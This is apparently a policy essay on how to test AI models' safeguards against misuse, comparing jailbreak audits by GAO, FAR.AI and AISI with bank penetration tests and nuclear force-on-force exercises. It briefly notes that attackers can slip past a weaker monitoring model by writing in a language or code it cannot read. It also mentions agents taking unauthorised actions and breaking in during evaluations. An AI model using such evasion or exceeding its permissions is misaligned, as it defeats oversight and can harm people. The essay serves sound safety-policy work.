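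The same is true of much of the centre's public work. In October 2026 Scale AI, in partnership with the centre, published a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risk of models in chemistry (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). In November the centre asked for comments on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", or how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). Both help to establish which models need strong safeguards.

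### The June 2026 executive order

Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order doesn't require anyone to attack a model's safeguards, sets no pass mark and states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing.

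In *Rapid Reaction*, a collection of comments from the Institute for Security and Technology, Jennifer Tang doubted that measuring capabilities alone would give a full enough picture of the risk. A benchmark may miss dangers that appear only once a company deploys a model and connects it to other tools. Safeguards are part of that deployment, and a model's score on hacking tasks doesn't show whether its filter works.

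The administration completed the framework around the beginning of August but has not published it. It covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, according to Ramkumar's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (2026). Developers and officials might disagree about which models those are. When the non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the text, the government replied on 30 October that all 30 records it had found were exempt from disclosure. The records include a seven-page framework dated 31 July (Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026)). The government and the non-profit had reached an agreement over the documents in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

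Government intervention has changed model releases. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them. Two weeks later OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing, but a White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)).

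Whichever description is right, no public test result explains either decision. Officials may have found a serious weakness in GPT-5.6 that OpenAI then fixed, or they may only have wanted time to strengthen computer networks before a model so good at hacking became widely available. The broad launch would be some evidence of better safeguards in the first case but not in the second. A customer who knows only that the government reviewed the model can't tell which happened.

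The secrecy may also affect testing in other countries. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unresolved whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose early access to the American models that account for most of its work on leading systems.

### Access beyond the prompt

GAO and FAR.AI attacked the models from outside, as most criminals would. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more access than this. With access to a model's internals, auditors can calculate which changes to an input will weaken its refusals instead of guessing. They can also train the model further to see whether it has abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out. With documents about its training and the developer's own test results, they would know where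 to look.

For safeguards, the advantage is that the auditor can see which layer stopped an attack. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests, and a separate filter blocks 95% of the harmful answers it does give. If the two fail independently, the share of requests that get through is

0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%.

An auditor testing from outside would see only that one request in 200 succeeded. But AISI points out that an attacker may be able to talk to a model in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model can't read. The filter would then block nothing, and one request in 10 would succeed. An auditor who could test the layers separately would notice how much depended on the filter and look for ways around it. An auditor limited to prompts might eventually think of the same trick, but would have less reason to try it.

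A failed attack on a model is more reassuring when the testers had more access, such as a view of a filter's scores. One objection is that such tests are unrealistic because criminals don't see those scores. But real attackers can make up for limited access with more people and time than a test lasting a few weeks allows. The objection also doesn't apply when an outsider breaks a model with only prompts and 12 hours, as GAO did.

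Private testers' access varies widely. 10a Labs had 20 hours to attack Fable 5's safeguards. When the non-profit METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it could read the model's reasoning, which a criminal could not have done. But METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its report. A report that needs the developer's approval can still be accurate, but the absence of bad news in it is weaker evidence that the testers found none.

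| Test | Access | Effort | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's comparison of two systems | By agreement with developers | Ten minutes and over seven hours | The times, but not the systems' names |
| GAO's covert tests | No help from developers | Under 12 hours per platform | All four failed, with individual results under letters |
| FAR.AI's leaderboard | The same conditions for all four models | Measured in dollars, up to about $14,000 | The models' names and the cost of breaking them |
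| 10a Labs' test for Fable 5 | An older model with Fable 5's safeguards | 20 hours | It got no help with ransomware |
| Reviews under the executive order | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | Unpublished | No results |

### Levels of assurance

A developer could call any test in the table an "independent evaluation". To prevent this confusion, Brundage and colleagues proposed four audit levels in January 2026. Brundage leads AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI developers. The group recommends the lowest level, which takes weeks, as a baseline for advanced AI generally, and the next level, which takes months, as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

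By this standard, GAO's and FAR.AI's tests are narrower than even a lowest-level audit, which would also examine the company's formal statements. The tests were still sufficient to refute robustness claims. Higher-level audits are mainly useful when the attacks fail and the auditor has to decide how strongly that supports a claim of robustness.

Audit levels would let a regulator require more scrutiny of a more dangerous model without prescribing each attack, and buyers could see when two audits differed in depth. But a level describes only how closely the auditors looked. A developer could advertise a second-level audit even if it found that the safeguards could be broken in ten minutes. An audit summary should therefore give both the level and the effort needed to break the safeguards for each kind of harmful request.

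The levels also barely reflect how skilled the attackers were. A team that has broken several strong safeguards can learn more from a week of access than a team that has broken none can from months. A trial attack on an older system with known weaknesses would help assess a team's skill too.

A 2026 American bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require independent audits and security testing of the most advanced AI systems, according to Tech Policy Press. If it passes, the rules on what auditors can access and what gets published will matter more than whether the audits are called independent.

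### Shortages, secrets and delay

Critics of compulsory outside testing point out that few people can do it well. Governments are competing for them with companies that pay more, and the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) refers to "the few places where institutional capacity remains" in the American government. This shortage is a serious constraint, but much less so for testing weak systems than strong ones. If testers stop at the first universal jailbreak, a system like the one in AISI's ten-minute case takes almost none of their time. Automated attacks like FAR.AI's could find many of the weak systems first, so that experts could focus on the models that withstand them.

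The strongest systems take much more labour to test. Matching the 1,736 hours that bounty participants spent on Anthropic's production classifiers would take 11 people attacking full-time for 20 eight-hour working days. Few organisations can spare that many testers, so regulators may have to pool theirs or accept that they can't match the testing behind every developer's claim.

Outside tests can also leak jailbreaks, expose models to theft or go wrong in other ways. AISI has published an incident report about an AI agent that took unauthorised actions during a routine cyber evaluation. In October 2026, AISI described how it had tightened the security of its tests and what work remained. A rule that gave many more organisations access to unprotected models would need to require similar security from them.

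Testers can keep their attacks secret and still publish the results. AISI withholds the details of its most dangerous test tasks but publishes how long its experts took, which doesn't help anyone build a weapon. The rules of a testing scheme can be public too. Tech Policy Press suggests that officials could keep their red-teaming benchmarks classified and still publish the criteria for choosing which models they review. Knowing those criteria seems unlikely to help a criminal.

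Developers also worry about delay. According to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft of the order would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, and some in the industry wanted 14. The final order's 30 days are close to the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations. Seven hours of attacks, or even GAO's 12, would fit easily into any of these periods, though testers also need time to prepare and to check their results.

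Ninety days would be a long wait for a model that its developer may replace within months. Shorter tests are enough to catch weak systems, and governments that want to test a strong one for longer can continue after release, as CAISI's agreements allow. But the public would then be using the model while testers are still looking for ways to break it.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A private auditor that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient, as do the technical services that car makers pay. It can be lenient without falsifying anything, by agreeing to a narrow scope, stopping when the agreed hours run out, or describing a serious jailbreak as an area for improvement.

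Public funding removes this incentive, but AISI still needs developers to keep giving it access. Its Trends Report states that it doesn't aim to compare specific models or developers, and it leaves the names out of the comparisons it does make. There may be good security reasons for this, but an institute that developers can shut out would have a reason to withhold the names even if there were none. Without the names, customers can't tell whether they are using the ten-minute system or the seven-hour one, which is what they most need to know.

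A government tester that is independent of a developer can still lack credibility if it answers to officials who are in a dispute with that developer. The Center for American Progress notes that the Trump administration was fighting Anthropic in court over a separate designation when it restricted the company's models, and warns that officials could favour one developer over another. The Center concedes that the restrictions may have been justified on security grounds. Outsiders cannot check this because the evidence has not been published.

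FAR.AI and GAO avoided both problems by using the access they could get without the developer's consent. They could decide for themselves whether to name the models, but they saw less. A regulator with legal power to demand access could combine their freedom with the deeper access that AISI gets by agreement. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act makes this possible.

### After the model changes

GAO tested the four platforms in spring 2026 and published its report on 18 November. By then OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic Fable 5. The report remains good evidence that the companies' safeguards failed in the spring, but someone deciding whether to trust the current products needs a newer test. Officials at the companies generally replied that they would keep improving safety, and only a repeat of the tests could show whether they have.

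A regulator couldn't repeat every expert attack after every update, but it could match the effort to the change. If the developer only adjusts its filter, testers can rerun the old jailbreaks. If the developer replaces the model or one of its safeguards, new attackers should get a fixed budget, such as the time it took to break the previous version. If a system took seven hours to break in March, withstanding seven hours of attack in September doesn't prove it is safer, but if it breaks in one hour, the developer has probably made it less safe.

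An audit could also state which system it covered and when its conclusions expire. Otherwise a developer can keep quoting a favourable result for a system it has since changed. The expiry date matters even if the developer changes nothing, because attackers improve.

Updates can also be a defence. When testers find a jailbreak in a model that runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can fix it for every customer at once. It can't do this for an open-weight model, which people download and run themselves. AISI reports that users can cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals and switch off its filters, and Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Because a weakness discovered after release stays in every copy, testing before release is most useful for these models, but the American framework exempts those made by US companies.

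## Mandatory attack exercises at banks and nuclear plants

The largest European banks and all operating American nuclear power plants must undergo attack exercises. At the banks, hired hackers spend at least 12 weeks trying to break into systems that customers are using. At the plants, a mock attack force with simulated weapons tries to reach the equipment that keeps the reactor safe. A public authority helps plan both kinds of exercise, but neither UN Regulation No. 155 nor Article 55 of the AI Act requires an authority to do so.

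A successful attack doesn't normally close the bank or the plant. The owner has to find out why the defence failed and repair it.

### Who has to test in the financial sector

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires "threat-led penetration testing". This kind of test imitates a whole attack on an organisation, including its staff and sometimes its buildings, whereas an ordinary penetration test looks for technical flaws, often in a single system. Companies must do a threat-led test at least every three years, though the authority can change the interval for a particular company, according to Springlex's copy of DORA's Article 26, *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022).

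The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. They cover banks that regulators classify as systemically important, clearing houses, securities depositories, the largest exchanges and insurers, and payment companies that handle more than €150 billion a year. An authority can exempt a company if its risks don't justify a test, and can add others. For the most significant banks, the authority is the European Central Bank (ECB), according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide* (2025).

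The rules follow TIBER-EU, a framework European authorities already used for such tests. Companies can use it as a handbook for meeting DORA's requirements.

### How a bank test works

A small control team of the bank's employees manages the test. The defenders, known as the blue team, don't know about it. An outside company supplies intelligence about likely attackers, and the testers carry out the attack. At least two test managers from the authority follow each test.

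| Stage | Time | What the authority does |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Up to 6 months | Approves the bank's choice of targets |
| Threat intelligence | Usually about 4 weeks | Approves the intelligence report |
| Attack | At least 12 weeks | Approves the plan and receives weekly reports |
| Reports and joint replay | Up to 10 weeks | Checks the reports from both sides |
| Summary and repair plan | Up to 8 weeks | Approves the summary and issues an attestation |

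A bank that uses all the time allowed and has the shortest permitted attack needs about 60 weeks to complete the exercise, plus the time the authority takes to grant its approvals.

The bank chooses which functions the testers will attack, but it has to list all its critical or important functions and explain in writing to an authority why it left any out of the test. The authority can refuse the proposed scope, for example if the bank omits its payment system to make the test easier.

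The intelligence company then looks for what a real attacker could find, such as leaked passwords or revealing posts by employees, and proposes scenarios based on groups that might target the bank. The control team picks at least three scenarios, which together must threaten the availability of a service, the integrity of data and the confidentiality of information. At most one can be based on a speculative future threat. Keeping intelligence separate from the attack makes it harder for testers to choose only the methods they are good at.

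The testers try to reach agreed objectives, called "flags", in the bank's live systems, such as the ability to change a payment instruction. Because the systems are live, a mistake could crash a service or destroy data. The rules therefore forbid testers from deliberately interrupting critical functions, and the head of the control team can suspend the test.

Secrecy keeps the test realistic, since defenders who expected an attack would be more alert than usual. Participants use a code name where possible. If an employee notices the intrusion, the control team stops the response from escalating and proposes a way to continue without revealing the test.

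Testers who get stuck can receive a "leg-up", which is information or access that lets them move on to the next step. Suppose an attacker has to get into the network, then move to a critical system, then do something harmful there. If the chances of success at each stage, given success at the one before, are *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the chance of a successful attack is

*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃.

Testers who never get past the bank's email filter learn nothing about *p*₂ and *p*₃. If *p*₁ is 5% and the other two are 90%, the attack succeeds about 4% of the time, but a better phishing email that raised *p*₁ to 50% would raise the success rate to about 40%. With a leg-up past the filter, the testers would discover how weak the inner defences were.

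After the attack, the testers report which flags they reached, what failed and which leg-ups they received. The defenders report what they detected. Both sides then replay the attack together, step by step, and explore weaknesses that the testers didn't have time to try. The bank must write a repair plan that gives the root cause of each problem, the proposed remedy, who is responsible and when they expect to finish. The rules don't require anyone to repeat the attack after the repairs.

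### Who the testers are

A team of outside testers must have a manager with at least five years' experience of penetration testing and red-teaming, and at least two other members with two years each. Together they must have taken part in at least five earlier assignments. Italy does not require its vehicle assessors to have experience of breaking into systems. A bank can hire less qualified testers in exceptional circumstances if it deals with the extra risk and the authority accepts its case.

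DORA lets some companies use their own employees as testers. The supervisor must approve this, and the company must avoid conflicts of interest, according to the recital to DORA that the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces. The testers must have worked for the company or its group's IT provider for at least a year. Every third test needs external testers, and a mixed team counts as internal. With one test every three years, a company could go nine years between fully external attacks. The most significant banks must always use external testers. The intelligence company must be external in every case.

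### What attackers find at banks

Britain has run a similar scheme, CBEST, for more than a decade. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* summarises 13 assessments of banks, insurers and other financial firms, in which the testers used 469 successful tactics, an average of 36 per assessment.

Many of the weaknesses were basic. Some firms had not installed security updates. Employees kept passwords in spreadsheets or on shared drives, and some help desks barely checked who was calling. Monitoring software was often too poorly configured to detect the attack early. Most of these firms presumably had rules against storing passwords in spreadsheets, so a review of their documents could easily have missed the problem.

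Readers can't calculate a failure rate from the 469 tactics, because the Bank of England publishes neither the number of failed attempts nor the number of firms where testers reached a critical system. There seem to be no comparable published totals for TIBER-EU tests.

The same basic problems recur. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023) said that its findings "again" showed the importance of cyber hygiene, meaning routine precautions that prevent common attacks. Testing may have done little to improve the sector, but the firms tested probably differ from year to year, so the repetition doesn't show that a firm ignored its own results. To show whether firms do, the regulators would have to publish the results of repeat tests at the same firm.

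The Bank of England asks firms to check that their fixes are effective as well as installed. It also wants them to change testing companies between assessments, and says regulators will ask for an explanation if they don't. A new team may try methods that the previous one overlooked.

### Why banks can't pass or fail

A TIBER-EU test "will not result in a 'pass or fail'", according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025). The ECB wants the tested bank to learn from the test and considers trust between the participants essential to a useful result.

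This makes sense because the bank controls much of the test. Its control team proposes the targets, chooses the testers and provides the leg-ups. If the bank could lose its licence over a captured flag, the team would have a strong reason to choose an easy target, delay a leg-up or quietly warn the defenders. The rules also strongly encourage authorities not to let test managers supervise the same bank during the test, partly so that the bank can treat the test as a learning exercise.

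Leg-ups would also complicate a pass mark, because a bank whose testers reached three flags after receiving a password may be better defended than one whose testers reached one flag without help.

The attestation that the bank receives confirms only that its test followed the requirements, according to Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26*. It lists the dates, the functions tested, the length of the attack, whether internal testers took part and which documents the authority examined. It doesn't have to record whether the testers reached any flags, so a bank that lost every flag can receive the same attestation as one that stopped every attack.

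The attestation is useful because it lets authorities in other countries accept the test instead of ordering another. It would become paper compliance only if the bank presented it as proof of security. The authority has much better evidence, because the summary it receives must list which flags the testers captured and which they missed.

### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run "force-on-force" inspections since 1991. The interval between inspections at each plant fell from eight years to three after the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Federal law has required the three-year cycle since 2005.

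The attackers imitate the "design basis threat", the characteristics, equipment and tactics that every plant must be able to defend against. They try to simulate the destruction of a target set, the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or the spent fuel.

An NRC background paper describes an exercise that takes two weeks on site. In the first week, inspectors tour the plant, study its defence plan and run through attacks on a model of the site. They then write scenarios aimed at possible weaknesses, helped by advisers from the military's Special Operations Command. Two weeks later, the mock force attacks, using laser equipment in place of live weapons. The plant's normal guards stay on duty while a second group defends against the mock attack.

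The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* gives the results of 18 inspections in 2025, 17 at power plants and one at a nuclear fuel facility.

| Outcome | What happened | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards protected the target set | 30 |
| Marginal | The attackers destroyed part of the set | 1 |
| Ineffective | The attackers destroyed the whole set | 2 |
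| Indeterminate | Something distorted the exercise too much to judge it | 0 |

The NRC cancelled another three exercises because of bad weather and a gap in government funding.

An ineffective exercise counted as a failure of the plant's protective strategy, and the NRC graded its significance from green, the lowest grade, through white and yellow to red. The plant had to put temporary protection in place where necessary, enter the problem in its corrective action programme and make lasting repairs. More serious grades can lead to extra inspections or even an order to shut down. However, all eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025 were graded green, which means "very low" significance. This label is odd for an exercise in which attackers destroyed everything they needed to damage a reactor, even if the NRC had good reason to think that the plant could correct the fault quickly.

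Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, recounts that by 1998 the NRC had tested 57 nuclear plants and 27 had failed, even though they had strengthened their security before the tests. Lyman, who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised the NRC's security rules, accepts that plants have improved significantly since then. The NRC also assumed a larger attacking force after 2001, so the improvement probably reflects better security rather than easier tests.

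According to the NRC's background paper, the exercises still reveal weaknesses that aren't readily observable in security plans or other documents. The NRC has inspected the same plants for decades, so this is some of the best evidence that reviewing documents can't replace testing with an attack.

The result for any single plant is much less certain. If attackers would win 20% of the exercises at a plant, its guards would still win two in a row 64% of the time. Combined figures for all plants are more informative, but to calculate them, someone has to record who won each exercise.

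### Complaints from both sides

Unlike the blue team at a bank, plant staff know when the exercise will take place. A surprise exercise would be dangerous because the guards are armed, but advance notice lets a plant prepare its best people. The plant also has two weeks to challenge scenarios it considers unrealistic or beyond the defined threat. After feedback from outside stakeholders, the NRC extended this period to three weeks, starting in 2027.

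Simulated combat is also artificial, since participants have to pause for safety and imagine the explosions. The NRC says that such features can skew the result, and plant owners have disputed scenarios that they thought gave the attackers an unfair advantage. Whether a plant wins or loses an exercise, the result is not certain proof of how it would fare against real attackers.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying group, manages one of the two mock attack forces, and the plant owners Entergy and NextEra manage the other. The NRC tries to limit this obvious conflict of interest by writing the scenarios itself, supplying standard laser equipment and having inspectors and military advisers supervise the attackers. These measures may leave the industry little influence over an attack, but a force that answered directly to the regulator would be easier to trust.

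The inspections are also labor-intensive. The NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) puts the usual effort at 393 inspector hours per force-on-force inspection, not counting the time of the plant's guards or the attackers.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes how many exercises were ineffective but keeps the details secret so that real attackers can't use them. People living near a plant so can't easily find out how its guards performed. Secrecy is sensible while a weakness, such as a hole in a fence, is unrepaired, but it is harder to justify after the plant has fixed it.

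### The changes of 2026

In February 2026 the NRC's staff proposed to stop labelling exercises "effective" or "ineffective", because the labels had created a "win or lose" mindset and led to disputes over scenarios. An ineffective exercise would no longer count as a deficiency in itself, but plants would still have to correct the weaknesses it revealed. Plants could also write the detailed scenarios, though the NRC would choose the targets and attack routes and have to approve the scenarios.

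The staff also planned to limit how many features of the defined threat one scenario can combine, using a scoring system the industry was developing. They would stop staging some tactics that are hard to simulate, such as attacks through narrow openings in the security boundary, and examine those openings in other inspections. This avoids unrealistic contests, but a real attacker could still use those openings.

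In April, the commissioners approved the change in how inspectors describe outcomes and the larger role for plants, but they also went further (NRC, *Staff Requirements*, 2026). They rejected the staff's proposal for two exercises per inspection and kept one, even though the staff had warned that a single exercise may end quickly or test only one line of attack. After the current cycle ends in 2028, the NRC is to stop conducting exercises and observe one that the plant runs.

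Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, told Nuclear News that the scenarios will be more realistic because plants know their facilities better than the regulator does. He said the NRC would still choose the target, and that both sides would learn more if they stopped worrying about who had won.

Lyman calls the plan to end NRC-run exercises legally dubious. By law, the NRC "shall conduct" security evaluations that include force-on-force exercises, and must mitigate conflicts of interest. The NRC might argue that it conducts the evaluation even if the plant runs the exercise. But the NRC's background paper lists three safeguards against conflicts of interest (independent attackers, standard equipment and scenarios written by the NRC) and says the NRC doesn't use them when it observes a plant's exercise. The staff has until June 2028 to present a transition plan, which will need to replace these safeguards.

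Dropping the labels also has a drawback, because without published outcomes, nobody outside the NRC could tell whether plants were doing better or worse under the new system. NRC staff expect to stop making formal determinations of outcomes, which would require a new format for the report to Congress. Bank tests have no pass mark, but the testers must record every flag they reach. The NRC could likewise stop treating a lost exercise as a violation and still publish whether the attackers destroyed the target set.

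### Which features suit AI models

The separate threat intelligence would transfer well to AI. An outside group could study how criminals misuse models and write attack scenarios, such as a ransomware gang using stolen accounts or a novice copying jailbreaks from a forum. The developer would then have less influence over which attackers its safeguards had to resist. Any defined threat leaves out some attacks, though. The NRC never required plants to defend against hijacked airliners, according to Lyman, who concedes that no practical defence exists. Banks have the option to include one speculative scenario, which is a modest way to look beyond known threats.

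A regulator could also copy the approval of scope almost unchanged. The developer would list every kind of harmful request its safeguards are supposed to block and explain any omissions from the test. Leaving out one subject can completely change the result, because safeguards vary so much between subjects.

Test attacks on a live product are generally safer for a chatbot than for a bank, because a jailbreak in one conversation doesn't disrupt service for other users, while an attack on a bank could interrupt its customers' payments. Testing an AI agent that can send emails or run programs needs more care, as the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during tests showed. Testers would need something like the banks' rules on suspending a test and cleaning up afterwards.

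Secrecy would help more with safeguards that employees operate than with the model's refusals. Employees who know about a test can tighten a filter for the week, and those who review suspicious accounts may pay closer attention, but their knowing doesn't make the model refuse more often. The developer could tell only a small control team of its own staff about the test. The model might still recognise a test that has a code name.

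The banks' timetable is much too slow for frontier AI, because a developer may replace its model before a 60-week test ends. A regulator could approve the scope and scenarios once a year and repeat only the attack for each major change to the model or its safeguards. The attack may take less than 12 weeks, since a jailbreaker can make hundreds of attempts in a day and doesn't have to move through a network undetected.

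Leg-ups, the help given to testers who get stuck, are probably the most useful feature to copy. If testers can't get past a model's filter after an agreed time, the developer could switch the filter off and let them attack the model's own refusals. The report would record this help so that nobody mistakes the second result for a break of the complete system. The EU's Code of Practice already allows testers to receive a model with fewer safeguards, but removing safeguards in an agreed order would show how much protection each layer adds.

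A joint replay of the attack should be easier for an AI developer than for a bank, because the developer has a record of every message. The developer would have to look for the cause, not just block the wording that worked. It should also invite the testers to attack again, which the bank rules don't require, because a repair may leave another way in.

The AI Office could also publish a yearly summary of common weaknesses, as the Bank of England does. Anonymity would be harder to preserve than for banks, because few companies develop the most capable models and readers could often guess the company responsible. The Office might as well name the developer once the developer has fixed the weakness.

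### Copies and repairs

Each bank has its own passwords, software and buildings, so testers who have broken into one bank have to do much of the work again at the next. But a jailbreak works on every copy of a model that has the same safeguards. Suppose breaking into a bank and finding a jailbreak each take three people 12 weeks of full-time work, or 1,440 hours. If the three people post the jailbreak online and 10,000 people use it, the work comes to less than nine minutes per user. A level of resistance that is adequate for one bank may therefore be too low for a popular model.

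Copying also helps testers, since one attack on a model provides evidence about all its identical copies, whereas the NRC has to visit every plant. But businesses connect models to their own data and tools, which may create new weaknesses. DORA partly addresses a similar problem by letting financial companies that depend on the same technology supplier take part in a pooled test, in which at least one scenario must include the supplier's systems. Companies that use the same AI model could similarly share the cost of attacking it, then test their own additions separately.

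A developer that runs a model on its own computers may be able to repair it faster than a bank can update thousands of machines. It can also add temporary protection, as nuclear plants do after a failed exercise, for example by switching off a feature until the repair is ready. For these models, a test without a pass mark can work much as it does at a bank, if the regulator can require the repair.

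This approach fails for open-weight models, because a repair plan written after release would protect only users of the next version. Testers would have to finish before release, with every safeguard a user could remove switched off. Somebody would then have to decide whether the result was good enough to publish the weights.
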